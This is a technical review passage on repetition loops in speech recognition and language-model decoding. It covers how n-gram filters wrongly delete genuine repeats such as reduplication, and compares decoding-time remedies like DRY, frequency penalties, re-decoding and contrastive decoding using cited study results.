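Filters do the most obvious damage to text in languages that double words for grammatical reasons. In *Looks can be Deceptive*, Ahmad, Khyathi and Bhattacharyya (2024) collected examples of this doubling, called reduplication, and separated them from accidental repeats. In Hindi, "jaldi jaldi" means "quickly" and "bohot bohot shukriya" means "thank you very much". In Indonesian, "orang" means "person" and "orang-orang" means "people". In Turkish, "ev" means "house" and "ev ev" means "every house". Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi and Samoan double words in similar ways. If a filter reduces the Turkish phrase to one word, the sentence still looks grammatical, so a reader has no sign that anything is missing.

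Which of these survive depends on how the program handles hyphens and long words. If it deletes hyphens, "orang-orang" (people) becomes one 10-letter word, which a word filter leaves alone. If it replaces hyphens with spaces, the result is two identical words, and a filter with k = 2 reduces them to "orang" (person). The rule for long words that López and colleagues use starts at 16 characters, so it would leave "orang-orang" unchanged but shorten "perempuan-perempuan" (women) to "perempuan" (woman).

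Most reduplication writes a word twice, so a filter that requires three copies leaves it alone. But a speaker can add a third copy for emphasis, and the filter would then cut "jaldi jaldi jaldi" to a single "jaldi". Keeping two copies would preserve the reduplication and add few errors. In the 12-word example, the second copy of the wrong word would turn a deletion into a substitution, so the WER would still be 58%.

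In the dataset that Ahmad and colleagues built, linguists and native speakers labelled 3,263 doublings as accidental and 2,340, or 42%, as reduplication. The sentences were chosen because they were likely to contain doublings, so 42% is not a natural rate, but it suggests that readers often can't tell from text alone whether a doubling is accidental. The researchers also found that in several large collections of Indian speech, mostly read aloud, most doubled words were either reduplication or transcription mistakes, and real stumbles were much rarer.

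They then trained language models to use the surrounding words to tell the two apart. The best reached F1 scores of 84% to 86% in the three languages. These scores don't show how well a loop filter would work, because people actually said the words in both classes. No one seems to have run a loop filter on reduplicated speech in these languages and counted the words it wrongly removed.

Collapsing doubled letters can change the meaning of Arabic text. The written words for "the kingdom" (al-mamlaka) and "the queen" (al-malika) differ only by a doubled letter. Alasmary, Nono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CANDLE* that collapsing it turns the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan into the Hashemite Queen of Jordan. They were studying social media spelling, where writers stretch words for effect, rather than decoding loops. A rule that keeps only one copy of a doubled letter would have altered 69%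 of 488,571 lines of clean newspaper text, because those lines contained legitimately doubled letters.

A rule that keeps two copies would have been almost harmless on that text, where Alasmary and colleagues found only 53 words with three or more identical letters in a row, most of them spelling errors. To correct surplus doubles as well, they trained a small model to restore the correct spelling from context. It got 5.4% of the newspaper lines wrong, and 23% of the 273 sentences they had selected because two spellings were possible. The model made these mistakes even though it used the whole sentence as context, which an n-gram filter does not do.

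English speakers also repeat words in ways that matter. A filter with k = 3 turns "call nine nine nine" into "call nine". In a roll-call vote, it turns "yes, yes, yes, no, yes" into "yes, no, yes", and the result of the vote is lost. In a long transcript, either error has a tiny effect on WER. Filters can also damage song lyrics, because a chorus repeats whole lines. *CAST* sends sung passages to a separate model and instructs it to keep the repeats that the singer performs. In its 100 test television programmes, 457 of 80,653 captions (0.57%) were marked as sung. Its detector flagged suspected loops in 0.61% of audio segments, so singing was about as common as suspected loops in these programmes.

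For people who stammer, whether a repeat is an error depends on what the transcript is for. A person dictating a message would want the filter to remove repeats, but a therapist counting them would not. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) scored recognisers against both a verbatim transcript and a transcript of the words the speaker intended. Insertions made up 40% of the errors against the intended text and 20% against the verbatim text. If a recogniser transcribes "I I I want want water" exactly as spoken, its WER is 100% against the intended text, "I want water", and 0% against the verbatim text. Filtering out the repeats lowers the first figure to 0% and raises the second to 50%.

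### Repeats that disappear before the filter runs

Speech recognisers lose many genuine repeats even without a filter. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that, in five-minute samples from 13 speakers, recognisers transcribed repeated and interrupted words correctly only 30% to 56% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% for repeated and interrupted phrases. Some of this loss is deliberate, because developers often design recognisers to leave out repeats such as "the the" to make the text easier to read, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Each omission counts as an error when the output is scored against a verbatim reference.

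Whisper loses much more on long runs. *Repetition, Not Length* tested large-v3 on clips made by joining copies of one recording. The model returned no transcript in 60 of 108 trials, and in the rest it wrote about a quarter of the true number of repetitions. In Spanish it wrote 19%, while the study's CTC model got the number right in both languages.

If someone says a word eight times and Whisper writes it twice, six copies are lost before the filter runs. A filter with k = 2 then deletes one more, while a filter with k = 3 keeps both, but neither setting can restore the missing six.

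The figure of one quarter may not carry over to natural speech, since identical clips joined together are an unusual kind of recording. In another part of the same work, which used ordinary synthetic speech, Whisper got the number of repeats right in 17.1% of cases and the CTC model in 18.2%. Such similar results would be surprising if Whisper always dropped three repeats in four. CTC models also have their own weakness here, because they can run identical neighbouring words together into one long string.

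Whisper can also transcribe too many repeats. Glazer and colleagues report that when a speaker says "hey" ten times, the transcript can contain hundreds of copies. With 200 copies, the WER would be 1,900%. Collapsing them to one would lower it to 90%, because nine of the ten words would be missing. A filter cannot recover the correct count, which is only in the audio.

Leaving looping clips out of the word error rate (WER) can hide how much speech a model drops, as one Malay version of Whisper shows. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* found that about 1% of clips, those with long runs of one token, added 27 points to this model's WER on genuine Malaysian speech. With such clips left out, its WER on noisy speech was 25.6%, better than large-v3's 34.5% on all the clips. But it returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech, and it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared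 with 70% for large-v3. Its training data had included many recordings without speech, which apparently taught it to write less in general. The losses were avoidable, since none of the 66 models that the study fine-tuned from large-v3 on a mixture including clips with exactly counted repeats deleted more than 0.6% of repeated speech.

### Are filters riskiest where loops are commonest?

Filters may do the most harm in poorly covered languages, for three reasons that differ greatly in how well they are supported. Recognisers seem to loop more on these languages, many of the languages use reduplication, and developers working on them have few resources for protecting genuine repeats.

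The evidence linking loops to poor coverage is thin, consisting mainly of the 27 extreme outputs that Suchardt and colleagues found. The link between poor coverage and reduplication is conjecture. Ahmad and colleagues document reduplication in Samoan and Hawaiian, but also in Mandarin, Indonesian, Turkish and Hindi, which have far more recorded speech. Their list also includes Tamil, one of the languages on which Whisper looped, but one shared language is weak evidence. None of these studies measures how often speakers reduplicate in the languages where recognisers loop.

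The shortage of resources is better documented. Ahmad and colleagues found no suitable recordings of spontaneous Telugu or Marathi. They had a language model write the training sentences from Hindi examples, and native speakers wrote the test sentences by hand.

If only the loop rate rises, a filter damages the same number of clips, and a smaller share of its changes are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips, each 12 words long, contain a genuine doubling. A filter with k = 2 damages those 100 however many other clips loop. If 10 others loop, 91% of its changes are harmful. If 60 loop, the share is 63%.

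Frequent loops make the damage harder to see. If each loop falls from 833% to 58%, as in the first example, removing 60 of them lowers the mean WER by 46.5 points, while the 100 damaged clips raise it by 0.8. An evaluator who looks only at the total would see a large improvement and have no reason to look for damage. On NeuroVoz, where there was almost nothing to remove, losing two words made the result negative. With k = 3, the filter in the first example would keep the whole gain and leave the doublings intact.

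The worst outputs may contain little text worth preserving. A filter would reduce many of the repetitive Malagasy transcripts that Diack and colleagues got from their fine-tuned Whisper to a few words and a fragment.

Discarding whole transcripts also damages a collection unevenly. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) removed every episode in which one 4-gram made up more than 5% of all 4-grams, and lost about 11% of its data. The team had noticed that Whisper looped especially during silence, music and switches between languages. The filter therefore probably removed a larger share of episodes from shows whose hosts mix languages, although the team did not measure this.

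Developers could measure the damage by running the filter on correct transcripts, where every change is a mistake. This needs no recogniser or audio, and Alasmary and colleagues used the same idea when they tested their model on clean newspaper text. The before-and-after studies of speech filters described above do not report such a test. The test would need transcripts that keep the speakers' repeats, and such transcripts can be hard to find. Ahmad and colleagues had to correct their Hindi telephone corpus first, because its transcribers had often left out the repeated words.

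## Preventing or repairing loops during decoding

A filter applied after decoding cannot recover speech that the decoder skipped while it was looping. Software that runs the model can act earlier, either by lowering the scores of tokens that would continue a loop or by decoding the same input again once a loop appears. The most detailed measurements of score changes come from text-only language models, so the effect of these changes on speech recognition is partly inferred.

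### Blocking and penalising repeated tokens

At each step the model gives every token v a raw score z(v), which the software converts to a probability. Blocking and penalties lower z(v) to z′(v) for some tokens before the decoding rule selects the next token.

N-gram blocking is the bluntest of these methods. It makes a token impossible if the token would complete a run of n tokens that the text already contains:

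z′(v) = −∞ if the last n − 1 tokens followed by v have occurred before, and z(v) otherwise

Suppose a recogniser has written "the 1st day of the 1st", with one token per word. An n-gram filter with n = 3 stops it from writing "day" next, because "the 1st day" has already occurred, so the loop cannot form. But the filter bans repeats anywhere in the text, not only adjacent ones. If a speaker says "I don't know" twice in one 30-second window, the recogniser can write the phrase only the first time and must then write something the speaker did not say.

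Penalties are softer. Three common ones act on single tokens:

- The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount β from every token that has occurred: z′(v) = z(v) − β.
- The frequency penalty subtracts an amount α for each occurrence: z′(v) = z(v) − α · count(v).
- The multiplicative penalty uses a factor ρ above 1. It gives z′(v) = z(v)/ρ if the score is positive and ρ · z(v) if it is negative.

Chen and Wang point out that the strength of the multiplicative penalty depends on where a model happens to place the zero of its scores, so one setting can be mild for one model and harsh for another. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the penalty's effect. With ρ = 1.1, a score of 20 falls by 1.8, while a score of 30 falls by 2.7.

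### Why a bounded penalty can leave a loop locked

Top-p sampling locks a position when the probability q of the loop's next token reaches the threshold p. A penalty d on that token lowers its log-odds by d, or by less if the other candidates also carry penalties. Chen and Wang prove that the position stays locked as long as

ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.9, a token is certain to be chosen once its log-odds, after any penalty, reach 2.2. A loop token with a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, so the penalty has to exceed 4.7 before any other token can be chosen. A presence penalty of 1 stays at 1 however often the phrase repeats. It only raises the probability at which the loop token is certain to be chosen from 0.9 to 0.961, and many loops exceed that probability through self-reinforcement.

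A frequency penalty of 0.5 that counts over the whole text reaches 5.0 after ten copies and unlocks this position. But llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default. If the loop is an eight-token phrase without internal repeats, that window never holds more than eight copies of each token, so the penalty stops at 4.0 and the loop stays locked.

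Chen and Wang checked this on the repeated phrases they had used to measure locking. The table gives the share of phrases that stayed locked throughout the last ten copies under top-p 0.9, for three of their eleven models.

| Penalty added | Keeps growing? | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Presence, 1.0 | No | 99% | 77% | 19% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | No | 99% | 56% | 15% |
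| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | No | 99% | 47% | 7% |
| Frequency, whole text | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bounded penalties can be enough for a model whose self-reinforcement is weak, such as Gemma-2-2B, and do almost nothing for Qwen3-8B.

A growing penalty also builds up on tokens that the text has to repeat. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote tables, lists and similar structured output, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of outputs that looped to the length limit from 54 to 7 out of 360. But the model produced only 43% of the items that the prompts requested, compared with 66% without the penalty. Much of this drop is probably due to the separators, which a long list repeats in every row.

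### DRY and its blind spot

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises a token only if it would continue a run that the text already contains. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and several similar programs have adopted it. Let M(v) be the length of the longest run at the end of the text that has occurred before and was followed by v. Then

z′(v) = z(v) − λ · b^(M(v) − a) if M(v) ≥ a, and z(v) otherwise

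With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.45 for four and 7.5 for six. A loop token with log-odds of 6.9 is therefore outweighed by the penalty once six tokens match, and the loop can break.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared DRY with the other methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended an earlier run of at least four tokens. That happened at 12.4% of steps with no control, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty, 6.5% with DRY and 4.3% with 4-gram blocking. Random score changes, applied as often as DRY acts, left the rate at 12.1%, so DRY works because of its matching. The measure also counts harmless repeats such as names and headings, so DRY may not have halved the number of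 loops.

DRY stops matching at "sequence breakers" and never penalises them. By default, these are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which tables, lists and dialogue need repeatedly. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers in a test on structured text, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token that the format required rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

The breakers also limit match length. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, M cannot exceed g − 1 and the penalty cannot exceed λ · b^(g − 1 − a). Suppose a model repeats the line "Status: open", and each word, the colon and the line break are one token each. The colon and line break are breakers, so no stretch is longer than one token. DRY therefore never applies a penalty, and the line can repeat until the output ends.

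Chen and Wang tested this on eleven models. For each model, they took the first 24 tokens of 40 sentences and inserted a colon at regular intervals. They then counted how many of the phrases that locked under top-p 0.9 stayed locked when they added DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Phrases still locked with DRY |
|---|---|
| 2 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 1 of 415 |
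| 12 | 0 of 412 |

When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, none of 2,843 phrases stayed locked. In ordinary generation with DRY, all 199 loops they found had at most seven tokens between breakers. DRY also seems to move some outputs into loops with fewer tokens between breakers. In four of their runs, it cut total loops from 233 to 109, but loops with at most five tokens between breakers rose from 70 to 83.

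The blind spot matters because loops are most common in the text that has the most breakers. Qwen3-4B, using the sampler its developers recommend, looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of the prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose.

Chen and Wang propose a second penalty that ignores breakers and counts copies instead of measuring their length. Let c(v) be the number of earlier places where the most recent 24 tokens also occurred and were followed by v. Once c(v) reaches 2, the penalty is 0.8 · 3^(c(v) − 2). For an eight-token phrase, 24 matching tokens span three copies, so the penalty begins at 0.8 after five copies and reaches 7.2 after seven. The table shows how many of 360 structured outputs per model looped until they reached the length limit.

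| Model | Recommended sampler | With DRY | With DRY and the count penalty | With the count penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 119 | 53 | 0 | 1 |

Some loops turned into near-repeats instead of disappearing. Adding the count penalty to DRY raised the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs with no exact loop but mostly near-duplicate lines from 8.9% to 12.2%. The share with either an exact loop or mostly near-duplicate lines still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4%.

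### What score changes cost

Correct text often repeats itself, and a rule based only on the output cannot tell this from a loop. Mathematics is a clear example, since derivations copy expressions from line to line. Chen and Wang measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder ones. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Recommended sampler | Change with DRY | Change with the count penalty alone |
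|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

With DRY, Qwen3-4B failed 85 MATH-500 problems that it had solved without DRY, and in 58 of them its output reached the token limit. In one problem, it correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

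Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY barely lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% without any control and 92.0% with DRY, while a multiplicative penalty lowered the score to 88.4% and n-gram blocking to 81.2%. Part of the disagreement with Chen and Wang may come from how far back DRY searches for matches, which was 1,024 tokens in Weidmann and colleagues' main tests and 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. But when Chen and Wang also used 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B recovered only 5.0 of its 14.2 lost points on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.8 of 11.4. Model size is a more likely reason, since a 70-billion-parameter model may have more ways to phrase a correct step, though neither study varied size alone. For small models, the loss in accuracy is large enough that anyone using DRY for reasoning should measure it first.

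Penalizing repetition does the most harm when a prompt asks for repeated text. Chen and Wang asked for text such as a sentence copied five times or a chorus after every verse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B succeeded in 95% and 91% of attempts with the recommended samplers, but in only 10% and 12% with DRY. In ten other tasks, every record had to include the same note of more than 25 tokens. With DRY, both models scored zero on all ten, and they inserted extra spaces into later copies, so the copies no longer matched. The count penalty alone did less harm. On a stricter set of copying tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts with its recommended sampler, 76 with the count penalty and 29 with DRY.

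The drawbacks also appear when a model describes an input. In *CoLMbo-SV*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares two voice recordings, writes a long report full of acoustic measurements, and ends by judging whether the speaker is the same. They tested different decoding settings on 200 pairs of recordings with one version of their model.

| Multiplicative penalty | N-gram blocking | Repeated trigrams | Numbers that match the measurements | Reports without a verdict |
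|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.7% | 74.0% | 6.0% |
| 1.15 | None | 12.7% | 72.8% | 8.0% |
| 1.15 | 6-grams | 7.0% | 69.6% | 1.5% |
| 1.15 | 4-grams | 3.6% | 67.8% | 0.5% |

Without controls, 12 of the 200 reports never reached a verdict. With the strictest setting, only one failed, because loops no longer used up the output before the conclusion. But accuracy fell, because the report format legitimately repeats the names of the measurements and blocking repetition forced the model to word them differently. Baali and colleagues chose the settings in the third row.

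*VideoSTF* reports a similar trade-off for models that describe videos. Sampling, rewording the prompt and dropping near-identical frames barely reduced repetition. In one model, a multiplicative penalty of 1.3 cut the share of repetitive descriptions from 61% to 10%, but it also lowered CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches an image, by 5.5%. A penalty of 1.2 left 36% of descriptions repetitive and lowered CLIPScore by 2.7%. An output counted as repetitive if any run of five tokens occurred more than once, which means that many of these descriptions did not contain a decoding loop. The model still answered multiple-choice questions about the videos as well as before, since those answers are too short to repeat anything.

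These side effects are probably more harmful in speech recognition than in open-ended writing. Open-ended text can use a different phrase when a penalty removes the first one, but a transcript has one correct wording.

### Decoding the same input again

Re-decoding applies only to outputs that fail a check. Whisper decodes a window again if the window fails the compression check or the average log-probability of its tokens is below −1, using a temperature of 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.

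Retrying has an advantage over applying a penalty mid-loop, because the decoder restarts the window and may never enter the loop. Once a loop is established, the decoder can be very unlikely to leave it by chance.

Raising the temperature makes decoding more random but gives the model no more information about the audio. If noise covers a word, the new attempt may replace the loop with a hallucination unrelated to the audio, which can pass both checks. The checks also reject correct transcripts of real repetition. If a crowd chants the same line ten times, a correct transcript compresses so well that it fails at every temperature. Whisper then keeps the attempt at temperature 1.0, which is the most prone to random errors.

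A system can avoid this last problem by keeping the first transcript when no retry passes. The television captioning system *CAST* decodes a suspicious segment again from the audio and keeps the original text if the repair fails. A failed repair then wastes only computing time, although a real loop may stay in the captions.

Output can also be limited according to the length of the recording, because people can say only so much in a given time. In the Whisper-small study of speakers with a speech impairment, the limit was 200 tokens for clips that averaged 2.4 seconds. At four words a second, such a clip holds about ten words, or 13 tokens in English, so the limit was about 15 times too high. A limit of ten tokens per second would stop the output at 24. This also cuts off long invented text that does not repeat, which an n-gram filter misses. It fails when a recording is mostly silence, because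 a 20-word loop is well under the limit for a 30-second window.

Changing the input slightly can also help. When a model's first description of a video was repetitive, *VideoSTF* gave the model a different view of the same video with the same number of frames. This repaired 41% of the repetitive descriptions without changing the model or its decoding settings. A speech recogniser could do something similar by moving the start of its window or cutting the recording at a pause. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a second run can't help without some change of this kind.

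### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding gives the input more weight at every step. The software runs the recogniser on the real audio and on a degraded copy, such as one buried in noise, and scores each token by

s(v) = (1 + α) · log p(v | text, audio) − α · log p(v | text, degraded audio)

where α sets the strength of the contrast. If the degraded copy carries no information, its probabilities reflect only the text so far. By Bayes' rule the formula then reduces, apart from a constant, to

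s(v) = log p(v | text) + (1 + α) · log p(audio | v, text)

The influence of the text stays the same, and the influence of the sound increases by a factor of 1 + α.

In the earlier invented example of a loop that continues after a noisy passage, ordinary decoding scored the loop's next word at 0.99 and the spoken word at 0.5. With α = 1, the factor of 100 by which the audio favors the spoken word is squared to 10,000. The scores become 0.99 and 50, so the decoder writes the spoken word.

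If the noise covers that word too, the sound fits both words equally well and the contrast changes nothing. The method can therefore help a decoder that gives too little weight to good evidence, but not one that lacks evidence. It also magnifies misleading sounds and runs the decoder twice for every token.

The contrast can also come from subtracting the scores of a second, smaller model. When Weidmann and colleagues did this with text-only models, the share of tokens that extended an earlier run rose from 12.4% to 14.5%. They had no smaller relative for one of the three models and used the model itself, but the share was still 14.0% with that model excluded. This result does not show whether a degraded recording would work better, since a text model has no audio to rely on.

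A decoder's neglect of its input may not explain every loop. *VideoSTF* found that the share of attention going to the video halved between the first and last 50 tokens of a description, and that it fell equally in looping and normal descriptions.

### Why comparisons need equal loop handling

A few loops can dominate an average error rate, so a study that controls loops in one system but not in another partly measures the effect of those controls. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, loop controls cut the character error rate of the unadapted Whisper-small by 26 points, to 77.57%, but lowered that of the adapted versions by less than five points.

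In the same study, the best adapted model had an error rate of 53.56%. Adaptation appears to cut the error by 50 points compared with the baseline without loop controls, but by only 24 points compared with the baseline with them. The second figure could rise to 29 if the controls also lower the adapted model's error by up to five points. Nearly half of the apparent benefit of adaptation therefore came from loops in the baseline's output.

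Published baselines vary partly for the same reason. An earlier study reported an error rate of 105.08% for the unadapted model on the same collection and later revised it to 89.98%. The two studies also chose and filtered their recordings differently, so loops may not explain the whole range from 78% to 105%. Using the highest figure as the baseline would still make almost any adaptation method look better than it is.

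Excluding the worst outputs raises the same issue. Suchardt and colleagues report that an unadapted Whisper-base had the best phone error rate on unfamiliar languages, 63.83%, when they excluded outliers. Excluding outliers favours the model that breaks down most often, so a fair comparison has to treat every system alike and state how many outputs were excluded.

A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 can be mild for one model and harsh for another, so using the same settings everywhere is not quite enough to compare systems fairly. Weidmann and colleagues instead tuned each method on separate development data with the same search budget, then fixed its settings. Reporting every system both without controls and with controls tuned this way would show how much of the difference between systems comes from loops.

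### Measures during decoding compared with a filter

The table compares these measures with the post-hoc n-gram filter. The last column concerns repeats that the speaker or the task really requires.

| Measure | What the user needs | Extra computing | Can it recover text lost to the loop? | Damage to real repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc filter | The finished text | Almost none | No | Deletes consecutive copies above its threshold |
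| Length limit | Control of the decoder | None, and it shortens loops | No | Small, unless someone speaks very fast |
| N-gram blocking | Control of the decoder | Very little | Yes, if the decoder returns to the input | Large, since it also bans repeats that are far apart |
| DRY | The token scores | Under 3% on a 3-billion-parameter model | Yes, in the same way | Large for copying and for reasoning in small models |
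| Count penalty | The token scores | About 5% when added to DRY | Yes, in the same way | About half as much as DRY in copying tests |
| Re-decoding | The model and the input | One full run for each attempt | Yes, if a retry succeeds | Small if the system keeps the original after failed retries |
| Contrastive decoding | The token scores and the input | About twice the decoding | Yes, if the input is clear enough | Not measured in these studies |

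The filter needs only the finished text, and the damage it does is easier to repair than the damage from blocking repeats during decoding. A user who keeps the original transcript can restore a wrongly deleted repeat, but a blocked phrase is never generated, and the decoder produces another in its place.

How often a measure intervenes matters as much as how it intervenes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clips loop and a detector also flags 10 clips of real repetition. Re-decoding the 20 flagged clips leaves the other 980 transcripts unchanged, whereas a penalty is active in all 1,000. Even the count penalty, which needs a match of 24 tokens, would have acted at least once in 38% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs that contained no loop and in 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For a recogniser that seldom loops, it is therefore safer to use the n-gram rule as a detector, decode the flagged clips again, and delete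 copies only where every retry also loops.
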